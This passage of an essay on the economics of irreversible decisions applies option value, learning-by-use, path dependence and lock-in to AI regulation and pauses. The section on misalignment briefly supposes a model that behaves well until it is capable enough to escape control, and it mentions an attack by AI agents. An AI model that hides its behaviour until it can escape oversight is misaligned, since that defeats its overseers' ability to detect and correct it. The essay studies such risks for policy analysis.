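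*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the American research institute Resources for the Future, defends the original theory with analytical and numerical results that suggest the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But the effect fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. After decades of work, climate economists have identified conditions under which waiting for knowledge favours caution, but they cannot presume that it generally does. An AI policymaker faces the same two-sided problem. The equivalent of an unnecessary power station might be a large licensing agency that a government sets up to guard against a danger that never appears.

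### Disputed odds, missing news and catastrophe

The example depends heavily on the 80% probability that the technology is safe. If that probability is below 75%, the technology loses money on average in the first period, and the government should wait even if it could undo the scale-up for free. If it is above about 86%, the government should scale up even if it could never undo it, provided that a late start costs nothing extra. Reversibility matters only between those two thresholds, which are 11 percentage points apart, and informed people disagree about the dangers of AI by far more than that. The calculation cannot settle their disagreement, but each side can use it to see how far its estimate would have to move before its conclusion changed.

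The government may also learn nothing by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility do not justify the extra value unless there is also an opportunity to learn. Suppose that the scale-up is irreversible and the government learns the truth after the first period only with probability $q$. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6q, so it beats an immediate scale-up only if $q$ is above one third. A government that delays without a research programme, or any other reason to expect an answer, may lose a period for nothing. The example also assumes that the government can learn the truth without using the technology. In some models, scaling up itself produces the information, which favours at least some scaling up.

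A government that waits may not be able to make others wait. If a rival scales up anyway and everyone suffers the harm, the government gives up its first-period gain without avoiding the harm. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, extended both option values to games between several parties and found that in these games the Dixit-Pindyck value no longer equals the expected value of information. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, concluded that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is a global problem. AI development has some features of both situations.

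A catastrophe that ends all later choices does not fit the example, since nobody would be left to incur $K$. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two senses of the word, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. The end of humanity would be irreversible in both senses, but the quasi-option value measures only the loss of flexibility.

Suppose that scaling up a dangerous technology causes a single loss of $L$, after which there are no more decisions. Scaling up now is worth $16 - 0.2L$ and waiting is still worth 8, so the government should wait if $L$ is above 40. If $L$ is above 80, scaling up has a negative expected value, and even a planner who ignored all future information would refuse. Option value therefore changes the decision only for losses between 40 and 80. For much larger losses, the reason not to scale up is the size and probability of the loss, and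 learning matters mainly because the government might later find that the technology is safe to use.

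## Learning by scaling up and learning by waiting

The two-period example assumed that the government would learn whether the technology was safe even if nobody used it. Suppose instead that it can learn this only if the technology is used. A government that waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, so it scales up based on the average payoff and can expect 2, compared with 8 in the earlier example, which had the same odds and payoffs. Scaling up at once is still worth 10 − 0.2K or 4, whichever is greater. The government should therefore scale up immediately, even if it can never undo the decision.

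Economists call the two sources of information learning by doing and learning by waiting. Economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about whether to slow down largely because they disagree about which matters more.

### Learning from the passage of time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. The harm grows in proportion to the technology's capability. Society learns about the danger at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

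No news is good news in this model. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen and $\lambda$ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As long as nothing happens, $\mu$ falls:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their numerical example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

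A sector should adopt once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. Sectors where misuse would do little damage reach that point first, and the others follow as $\mu$ falls. The best path is therefore gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. The expected loss is proportional to $\mu$, so the damage a sector can tolerate rises roughly with $1/\mu$. A fall in $\mu$ from 4% to 2% therefore lets far more sectors adopt than a fall from 20% to 18%.

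Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that half the adopters would be stuck after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so losing a few years at the start matters less.

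This result reverses if the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that it also reverses if the damage stays constant as capability grows. They argue that many of the feared harms of generative AI do grow with capability. The convex path also depends on how sectors differ. If they differ in how well the technology suits them, but not in how much damage it could do, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

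In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if the rate varied by sector. A regulator that lacks the information to set these rates could still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period.

### Learning from real-world use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society can learn about a technology's harms without using it, a process he calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing without adoption and finds out for certain whether the harm exists if adoption is complete.

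If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn by using the technology gives even a pessimistic government a reason to go ahead. With the payoffs from the earlier example and free reversal, using the technology is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 40%, compared with 25% without learning. When the chance is between 25% and 40%, the government accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is dangerous.

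When adoption is irreversible, partial adoption can be the best choice if the scale of use also determines how much the government learns. In the earlier example, the best choice was always all or nothing. At a 20% chance of danger, adopting at two thirds of full scale is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 at full scale and 2 for waiting, so an optimistic government should hold back some use in case it learns that the technology is dangerous. Even a pessimistic government may have a reason to adopt partially. At a 28% chance of danger, the technology loses 1.2 per period on average at full scale, but adopting at 40% of full scale is worth about 0.3, slightly more than never using it.

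Gans's case is most convincing for harms that depend on how people react. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot makes schoolwork harder to assess, but it could not easily show whether pupils lose motivation over several years or benefit from a personal tutor. Drugs and building materials behave more predictably outside the laboratory, and regulators commonly test them before approval. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, so his conclusions do not necessarily apply to the loss of human control over AI.

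*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, presents the case for a pause as a case for learning during it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or first tests it in a restricted setting and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

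Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn about misuse and safe use from early adoption, and suggest that this could justify trials in a few sectors. The remaining disagreement is over how much use this learning requires and whether anyone can stop a trial once it begins.

### A speed limit that allows for both

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In each period, a company chooses a level of technology, which can represent how far it has developed a system or how widely it has deployed it. The level can rise or stay the same but never fall. People learn as the level rises and as time passes, and the two kinds of learning may interact, since some side effects become visible only after enough use and enough time.

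The company is keener on the technology than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator can choose among taxes, caps and more elaborate rules that depend on everything the company has done so far.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. To set it, the regulator works out how it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself. In simplified notation, it solves

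$$\max_{\ell_1\le\ell_2\le\dots\le\ell_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(\mu_1,\ell_1)+\beta\,V(\mu_2,\ell_2)+\dots+\beta^{T-1}\,V(\mu_T,\ell_T)\right]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the level of technology in period $t$, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is society's expected payoff in period $t$. The payoff depends on $\ell_t$ and on $\mu_t$, which in this model is the current probability that the technology is good. The solution is a plan that responds to news, and the level it prescribes for each period becomes the company's cap. The company pays nothing as long as it stays at or below the cap.

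Their first theorem is that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as it would if the regulator made every choice using public information, whatever the company knows and however strongly it favours the technology. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case the regulator cannot improve on its own plan.

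The harder part of the proof concerns companies that stay below the cap. Such a company gives up gains it values relatively highly to avoid harm it feels relatively little, so if restraint is worthwhile for the company, it is worthwhile for society too. Suppose, in the two-period example, that the public learns nothing without use, so the regulator permits an immediate and irreversible scale-up worth 4. If the company secretly knows whether the technology is dangerous, it will use the technology only if it is safe, and the expected value to society is 16.

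The second theorem is that the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. The proof requires a finite number of technology levels. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a replacement would do at least as well in every remaining case and better in some. A rule with the same cap that also reduces a company's charges as it scales up towards the cap is not time-consistent. The regulator would later want to remove that incentive, so that a company with bad news would be more willing to stop.

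This matters because companies anticipate rule changes and may speed up or hold back to influence the next rule. An adaptive speed limit remains the regulator's best choice at each later date, so it does not depend on a promise that the regulator will be tempted to break. That partly answers the concern of the New Zealand stakeholders who did not trust the authorities to take the later steps in flood protection, though it doesn't help if a new government has different aims.

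The worst-case guarantee also covers only uncertainty about the company's knowledge and preferences. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous, which is the number people dispute. The model has one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight. They write that stronger systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They cite no evidence for this, and three months later Amodei pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down. Even if they are right about the outcome, a good result does not prove that the gamble was sensible. In the original example, an irreversible scale-up turns out well four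 times out of five, even though waiting is worth twice as much.

### Pilots before commitment

A company that adopts AI for its own operations faces a smaller version of the same choice. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. Whatever the company does, it will see next period how much AI has improved. But it can only learn how to fit AI into its own work by using it. A pilot gives it some of that knowledge while leaving it free to deploy later or abandon the project.

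Much depends on what share of future progress an installed system can absorb without new investment. This share is high if the company can easily swap models. In Tewari's example, AI capability is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8, a pilot costs 0.12, and full deployment costs 2.

| Share of future progress captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

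If expected capability rises to 2.4, the pilot's value increases to 0.726, while deploying the inflexible system is worth only 0.016. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to commit later, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here the danger is that the inflexible system will become obsolete.

A pilot is better than waiting only if the knowledge it produces is worth more than the pilot costs and remains useful when the model changes. Tewari is a venture investor, his numbers are illustrative, and his analysis covers a firm's profits but not harm to others. He also assumes that the firm can abandon a pilot at no further cost. A government that allows a trial of a dangerous technology cannot take that for granted.

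### What experience reveals about misalignment

People who favour continued development can point out that researchers need capable models to study misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended goals. Nobody could have observed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents without running them. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. But Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk.

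The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. If a dangerous model would reveal itself during a year of use with probability $q$, a quiet year changes the probability of danger from $\mu$ to

$$\tilde{\mu}=\frac{\mu(1-q)}{\mu(1-q)+(1-\mu)}$$

A quiet year lowers a 20% probability to about 2% if $q$ is 90%, but only to about 18% if $q$ is 10%. The second case could apply to a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control. More users would not necessarily help, because they might all see the same good behaviour.

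Developers can also learn about misalignment by testing a strong model privately, whereas many of the social harms that concern Gans appear only after release. Pausing development therefore delays different information than pausing deployment does. Some proposals try to limit the speed of development while keeping the benefits of study. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that a company wait nine months before using a new model for its own AI research.

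### Do the lessons carry over to stronger models?

Research on today's models is more useful if its results still apply to later ones. If the results don't apply, a company might do better to build stronger models first and pause afterwards. Gan examines this choice in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the company develops AI at full speed in this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can pause development once, for 12 months, and move the freed computing power to safety research.

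| Safety research at the end of the period | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
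| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Building stronger models first noticeably reduces risk only if research becomes more productive and much of the early knowledge loses its value. Even then, the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%. These figures depend on assumptions, and a larger rise in productivity or a greater loss of knowledge could strengthen the case for a later pause.

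A late pause carries its own risk because the existing model stays in use while researchers work. If safety research produced nothing, a pause would only prolong people's exposure to that model. In Gan's main scenario, where research productivity is constant and early knowledge keeps its value, pausing stops reducing the overall risk after about month 16 or 17. By then the current model is already dangerous, and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

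## Why switching tends to become more expensive with time

The switching cost $K$ was fixed in the two-period example, but on the Waal it grew because people built houses behind the first dike. Social scientists call the general process increasing returns, meaning that each step along a course makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson (2000) points out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that the cost of exit also rises, since alternatives that were once plausible fall further behind.

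### How early adopters decide for later ones

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents a simple model of the process. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose between them in random order and keep the one they choose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

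Suppose that someone who prefers B would get a basic value of $b$ from B and only $a$ from A, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds $s$ to its value. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of earlier adopters, this person will still choose A if

$$n_A-n_B>\frac{b-a}{s}$$

Once A's lead passes this point, everyone chooses A and the lead only grows.

With invented values of 10 for $b$, 6 for $a$ and 0.1 for $s$, the threshold is a lead of 40. If the people who prefer A have mirror-image tastes, each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If A gains a lead of only 20, its chance rises to about 74%.

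The model also shows why late intervention costs more. When A is 41 ahead, a government can get people who naturally prefer B to choose it again by paying slightly more than 0.1 to each person who chooses B. When A is 100 ahead, the payment has to be more than 6 to win over the same group, and more than 14 to win over everyone else. Arthur warned in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that a government trying to keep both technologies alive has little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

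Arthur's examples include the car engine. Petrol gained a small lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, large manufacturers switched to it, and mass production made it dominant. He cites later engineering work suggesting that steam might have done as well with equal development. But petrol also had an ordinary economic advantage. It was then a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, as Unruh (2000) notes in *Understanding carbon lock-in*.

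Nuclear power is another case. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of the civilian industry. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, won instead, despite a reputation as inferior to other designs. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their success largely to the US Navy, which had developed them early for submarines and whose needs were quite unlike those of a power company. By the time other designs were ready for the market, there were already years of experience with light-water reactors.

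Pierson lists four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified. Large set-up costs favour continued use, people learn by using a technology, its value rises when others use it, and people try to pick the option they expect to win. Some technologies lack these features, such as hydropower, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out. Two technologies can share a market indefinitely if learning levels off.

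### Typewriters and typists

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, studied technical compatibility using the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival machines soon appeared, some with a more sensible layout whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

The inventors of touch typing then adapted it to QWERTY. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main manufacturers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

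Keyboards became cheaper for manufacturers to change, while the total cost of retraining typists rose with their number. Manufacturers therefore adapted the machines to the typists. Someone who looked only at hardware costs would have concluded that switching was becoming easier.

David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard layout paid for itself within ten days. If that is right, retraining a typist cost little, but neither employers nor typists had a good reason to pay for it. An employer who retrained a typist could lose her to another firm, and a typist who retrained at her own expense might not find a Dvorak machine to work on.

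### Policies that create their own defenders

A public policy encourages people to learn particular skills, form organisations and make plans that depend on it. These adaptations continue to produce benefits, which is why Pierson objects to calling them sunk costs. A new policy has to match those benefits or compensate people for losing them.

Unlike a customer, who can go to another shop, a citizen who dislikes a law is still subject to it and has to help assemble a majority to change it. Groups that are already organised have an advantage because they have already done the work of setting up. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. The study covers only groups that became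 very large, so it is weaker evidence of how long an ordinary lobby lasts.

People in power can also rewrite the rules to strengthen their own position. Some make their laws hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to win a later election. Politicians who switch face the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits often come under a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, which he called "some other guy's problem".

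### When technology and institutions support each other

Unruh combined the technical and political mechanisms to explain why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels after they knew it was harmful. Cars, for example, depend on roads, filling stations and traffic rules, and on the organisations that manage them. These organisations develop alongside the technology and help to keep it in use. A cleaner alternative may therefore fail even if the technology itself is better. Unruh calls this carbon lock-in and describes it as persistent but not permanent.

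As evidence, Unruh points to energy savings that would also have saved money. A 1980 British government study found that the country could cost-effectively cut the energy it used per unit of output by 20%. After it had made those savings, a 1990 study found that it could cut a further 20%. Economists who assume that markets work efficiently reply that such measures must have hidden costs, or firms would already have adopted them. He acknowledges that systematic research had not settled the question.

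*Re-examining policy stability in climate adaptation through a lock-in perspective* (Groen, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) uses documents and interviews to trace the levee effect in English coastal defence. The national funding formula gives priority to protecting people and property, which favours sea walls over alternatives such as moving the defences inland. Once a wall exists, people expect the government to maintain it, and each new building behind it makes further spending on the wall look like better value. Official policy calls for a wider mix of measures, but the formula still makes walls easier to fund. The cost of changing course can rise in this way even if nobody opposes the change.

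### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, society can control it easily but knows too little about its consequences to see what needs controlling. By the time the consequences are clear, the economy depends on the technology so much that controlling it is slow and expensive.

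In the two-period example, the decision to scale up should depend on the cost of reversal when the government learns of the danger. If that cost is 5 on the first day but has risen to 20 by the time of the discovery, waiting is the better choice, but a planner who counts only the first day's cost will scale up.

Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, and actively looking for signs of error. He did not conclude that society should refuse new technologies until it understands them.

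### How common is costly lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of these theories. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In a 1956 trial for the US government, for example, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than colleagues who had extra practice on QWERTY.

In a 1995 article, they distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

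- First degree: an early choice persists but does no harm. A country that drives on the left is no worse off than one that drives on the right.
- Second degree: the choice looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time.
- Third degree: people end up with a worse outcome although a better one was known and worth the cost of reaching.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a real economic failure, and they think it is rare because the owner of a better product can profit by helping people switch, perhaps by selling it cheaply at first. Arthur's model excludes this because nobody in it owns either technology.

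Laboratory evidence partly supports those who doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But participants in these experiments did not have to rebuild factories or overcome lobbying for the inferior product.

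Pierson accepts that the critics' argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products, but replies that it applies only where an investor can capture the gains from a better choice. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one, and markets rely on institutions that no investor created. David presented the keyboard only as an illustration and left open how much of the economy behaves the same way.

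Much of this dispute does not matter for transfer costs. A country that drives on the left would pay a lot to change sides, even though its original choice was harmless. A second-degree mistake can be just as expensive to reverse, and it may be the most likely kind in AI, because people have to choose a strategy before they know its consequences. The critics' argument is a reason not to assume that a strategy survives only because leaving it is expensive, since it may still be the best one available.

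Old standards also get replaced. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Britain adopted metric units for many purposes. Pierson considers that change fairly easy because the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time, which a government could order. DVDs and then streaming replaced the VHS cassette, a common example of lock-in. Hanger-Kopp, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and operationalizing path dependency*, note that absolute lock-in is rare in practice, although dams and dikes can commit planners to one approach for 40 to 80 years.

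### The same mechanisms in AI

AI companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres, but this equipment may commit them to a strategy for less time than a dike commits a government. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, links the persistence of fossil fuels partly to the long life of energy infrastructure. Companies replace AI chips after a few years, although the buildings and power connections last longer. A pause would waste less equipment if it began when a generation of chips was due for replacement.

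The spread of know-how and users' dependence on AI may be harder to reverse. Engineers who have learned to train a strong model take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, and copies of open-weight models remain in circulation. A hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around an AI service may be able to replace the software easily, but it would need to retrain its staff, much like an office full of QWERTY typists changing keyboards.

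These mechanisms can entrench cautious strategies as well as fast ones. A licensing agency has staff and procedures, and the companies it regulates have already paid to comply. Those companies may prefer to keep rules that burden new competitors. A long pause can also make restarting more expensive.

Some barriers to switching shrink with time. If inspectors become better at detecting secret training runs, a country can join a pause with less fear of losing its lead to a rival that cheats. If the public becomes more worried about AI, a legislature can more easily pass a strict law. A serious accident could have the same effect overnight. Unruh (2002) similarly argues that escape from carbon lock-in may require a push from outside the system. But waiting for an accident is a poor plan, because it may be the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

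Nobody has measured how these effects add up for AI. The table gives only the direction in which each one is likely to push.

| Mechanism | Counterpart in AI | Likely effect over time |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | Installed chips and data centres | A pause becomes more expensive, less so when chips are due for replacement |
| Learning | Spread of know-how | A pause or restricted release becomes harder to enforce |
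| Compatibility | Users who depend on a model | Withdrawing or restricting the model becomes more expensive |
| Expectations | Companies that expect rivals to continue | Pausing alone becomes less attractive |
| Political constituencies | Lobbies for AI companies, or for strict rules | Any change the lobby opposes becomes more expensive |
| Institutions | Regulatory agencies | Tightening rules becomes cheaper, and returning to voluntary commitments more expensive |
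| Technology and institutions together | Governments that rely on AI for revenue or services | A pause becomes more expensive |
| Better verification | Inspection of chips and training runs | A joint pause becomes cheaper |
| Rising public concern | Voters who want stricter control | Binding law becomes cheaper to pass and more expensive to repeal |

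## Technologies abandoned after they were built out, and what that cost

Governments have sometimes abandoned a technology or standard after whole industries had adapted to it. Four such reversals left enough evidence to compare: Sweden's switch to driving on the right, the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, Germany's nuclear shutdown, and Japan's nuclear shutdown. Researchers or officials have tried to measure the cost of each, but their figures vary in quality and don't all cover the same thing.

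### Sweden changes sides

The Swedish figure comes closest to a pure transfer cost. Right-hand traffic costs no more to run than left-hand traffic, so Sweden would have avoided almost all of this spending if it had started on the right.

Sweden could have switched to driving on the right earlier for much less money. According to a committee report to the Swedish parliament (1961), experts recommended in 1935 that the country switch without delay because it would cost more later. The estimates below come from the bill that proposed the switch, the Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963). The final cost comes from BBC Worklife's *A ‘Thrilling’ Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight*.

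| Year of the switch | Cost in millions of kronor |
|---|---|
| 1943 (estimate) | 16 |
| 1946 (estimate) | 27 |
| 1958–59 (two estimates) | 150 and 215 |
| 1965 (estimate) | 325 |
| 1967 (estimate in the bill) | about 400 |
| 1967 (final cost) | 628 |

The final cost was 39 times the estimate for 1943. Inflation explains part of the increase, and the later estimates may cover more items. But even if prices had tripled, the cost would still have grown by about 11% a year after inflation, well above the 3% discount rate in the Waal example. Waiting therefore made the switch more expensive in present value too. The final cost was 57% above the estimate in the 1963 bill, but only 5% above a two-year-old budget, according to BBC Worklife.

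Delay reduced one cost, that of dealing with Stockholm's trams. The city planned to close its tram network by 1971 anyway. Converting the trams in 1965 or 1966 would have cost about 14 million kronor, whereas a switch in 1967 could coincide with the closure and cost about 7 million.

Sweden's parliament approved the switch to right-hand driving in May 1963 by almost six votes to one, although 83% of voters had rejected it in a referendum eight years earlier. The country then took four years to prepare. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* explains how this helped operators replace their buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. They had bought 4,020 new buses by the day of the switch, but more than half of these replaced buses already due to retire. Only about 1,000 buses left service a year or more early. Stockholm also postponed some paving and new traffic signals until the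 switch, and this work made up 15–20% of the city's costs. The official total therefore somewhat overstates the transfer cost.

Vehicle owners paid for almost all of Sweden's switch to driving on the right through a temporary tax of 20 to 75 kronor a year. Slightly more than half the money went to converting buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40% to streets and traffic controls. In the early hours of 3 September 1967, traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and started again on the right.

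Road deaths in Sweden fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, although opponents had predicted carnage. BBC Worklife attributes the fall largely to extra caution and says that accident and fatality rates returned to their old levels within about three years.

In *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, Roesel (2017) found a larger and more lasting benefit. Before the switch, almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view when overtaking. Roesel built a comparison group from other European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when they all drove on the right, then measured how much worse Sweden had done before the switch. He concluded that right-hand traffic reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that an earlier switch would have saved more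 than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

The number of cars was growing fast, so total deaths could rise again even though driving had become safer. Roesel's estimate assumes that the comparison countries were as good a match before 1967 as afterwards. If it is even roughly right, the lives lost to the delay far outweighed the money spent on the switch. Fear of accidents had been one of the main arguments for staying on the left.

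### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

Refrigerators and air conditioners once depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to eliminate them. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

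Some forecasts of the cost of phasing out CFCs were alarming. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, predicted that the phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States alone. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that the main substitutes would cost two to three times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $2,250 a tonne.

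The transfer cost of abandoning CFCs comes mainly from having to alter equipment designed for them or scrap it early. The National Academies left this cost out of their calculation. The higher price of a substitute is not in itself a transfer cost, because a country that had never used CFCs would also have to pay it.

The final cost is harder to find than the forecasts because most of it was spread across the prices of appliances and repairs. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the environmental institute IGSD, notes that CFCs and similar chemicals are also greenhouse gases. It calculates that even if everything the treaty's fund for poorer countries spent were counted as climate spending, the cost would be below $0.10 per tonne. This figure covers only the fund's spending, not what companies and customers in rich countries paid,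 so it cannot show that the think tank's forecast for America was wrong. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* rejects the claim that the treaty achieved its goals at minimal cost.

Forecasts of regulatory costs turn out too high more often than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Often the forecast was too high because the rule cut pollution by less than planned, so the benefits may have been smaller too.

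*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that counting how often forecasts were too high does not prove they were biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of rule costs 50 nine times out of ten and 550 the tenth time. The average cost is 100, so a forecast of 100 is unbiased even though it is too high nine times out of ten. A government that expected every switch to cost less than forecast would be unprepared for the one in ten that costs much more.

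Poorer countries had less money to replace equipment and had done less to cause the problem. The treaty gave them more time, and richer countries paid into a fund to cover the poorer countries' added costs. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026, with about $4.5 billion in financing. It has paid for new equipment, national ozone offices, and training for technicians and customs officers.

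The work continues almost 40 years after the treaty, partly because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments have since agreed to cut these as well, so a company that replaced its equipment once may have to do so again. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports that the fund will need an estimated $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. IGSD expects the ozone layer to recover by 2066.

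### Germany closes its reactors

Germany gave up nuclear reactors that still worked and were cheap to run. It had spent decades building up its nuclear industry, and in 2011 it had 17 reactors, which had supplied about a quarter of its electricity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the social cost of closing more than half of this capacity at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

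Germany changed its nuclear policy several times. Around 2000, a centre-left government negotiated a plan to close all reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests across Germany. Within about two months, Merkel's government returned to the 2022 deadline and decided to close eight reactors immediately and permanently.

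Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and coal became cheaper, so comparing the country before and after 2011 would not reveal the cost of this decision. In a draft of their article, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) instead estimated what would have happened without it. They used a machine learning program and hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much electricity each plant would produce in each hour, once with the closed reactors still running and once without them. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

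They found that coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost output. The largest cost came from deaths from air pollution among people living near or downwind of the coal plants. Electricity customers paid higher prices, while most electricity producers made larger profits.

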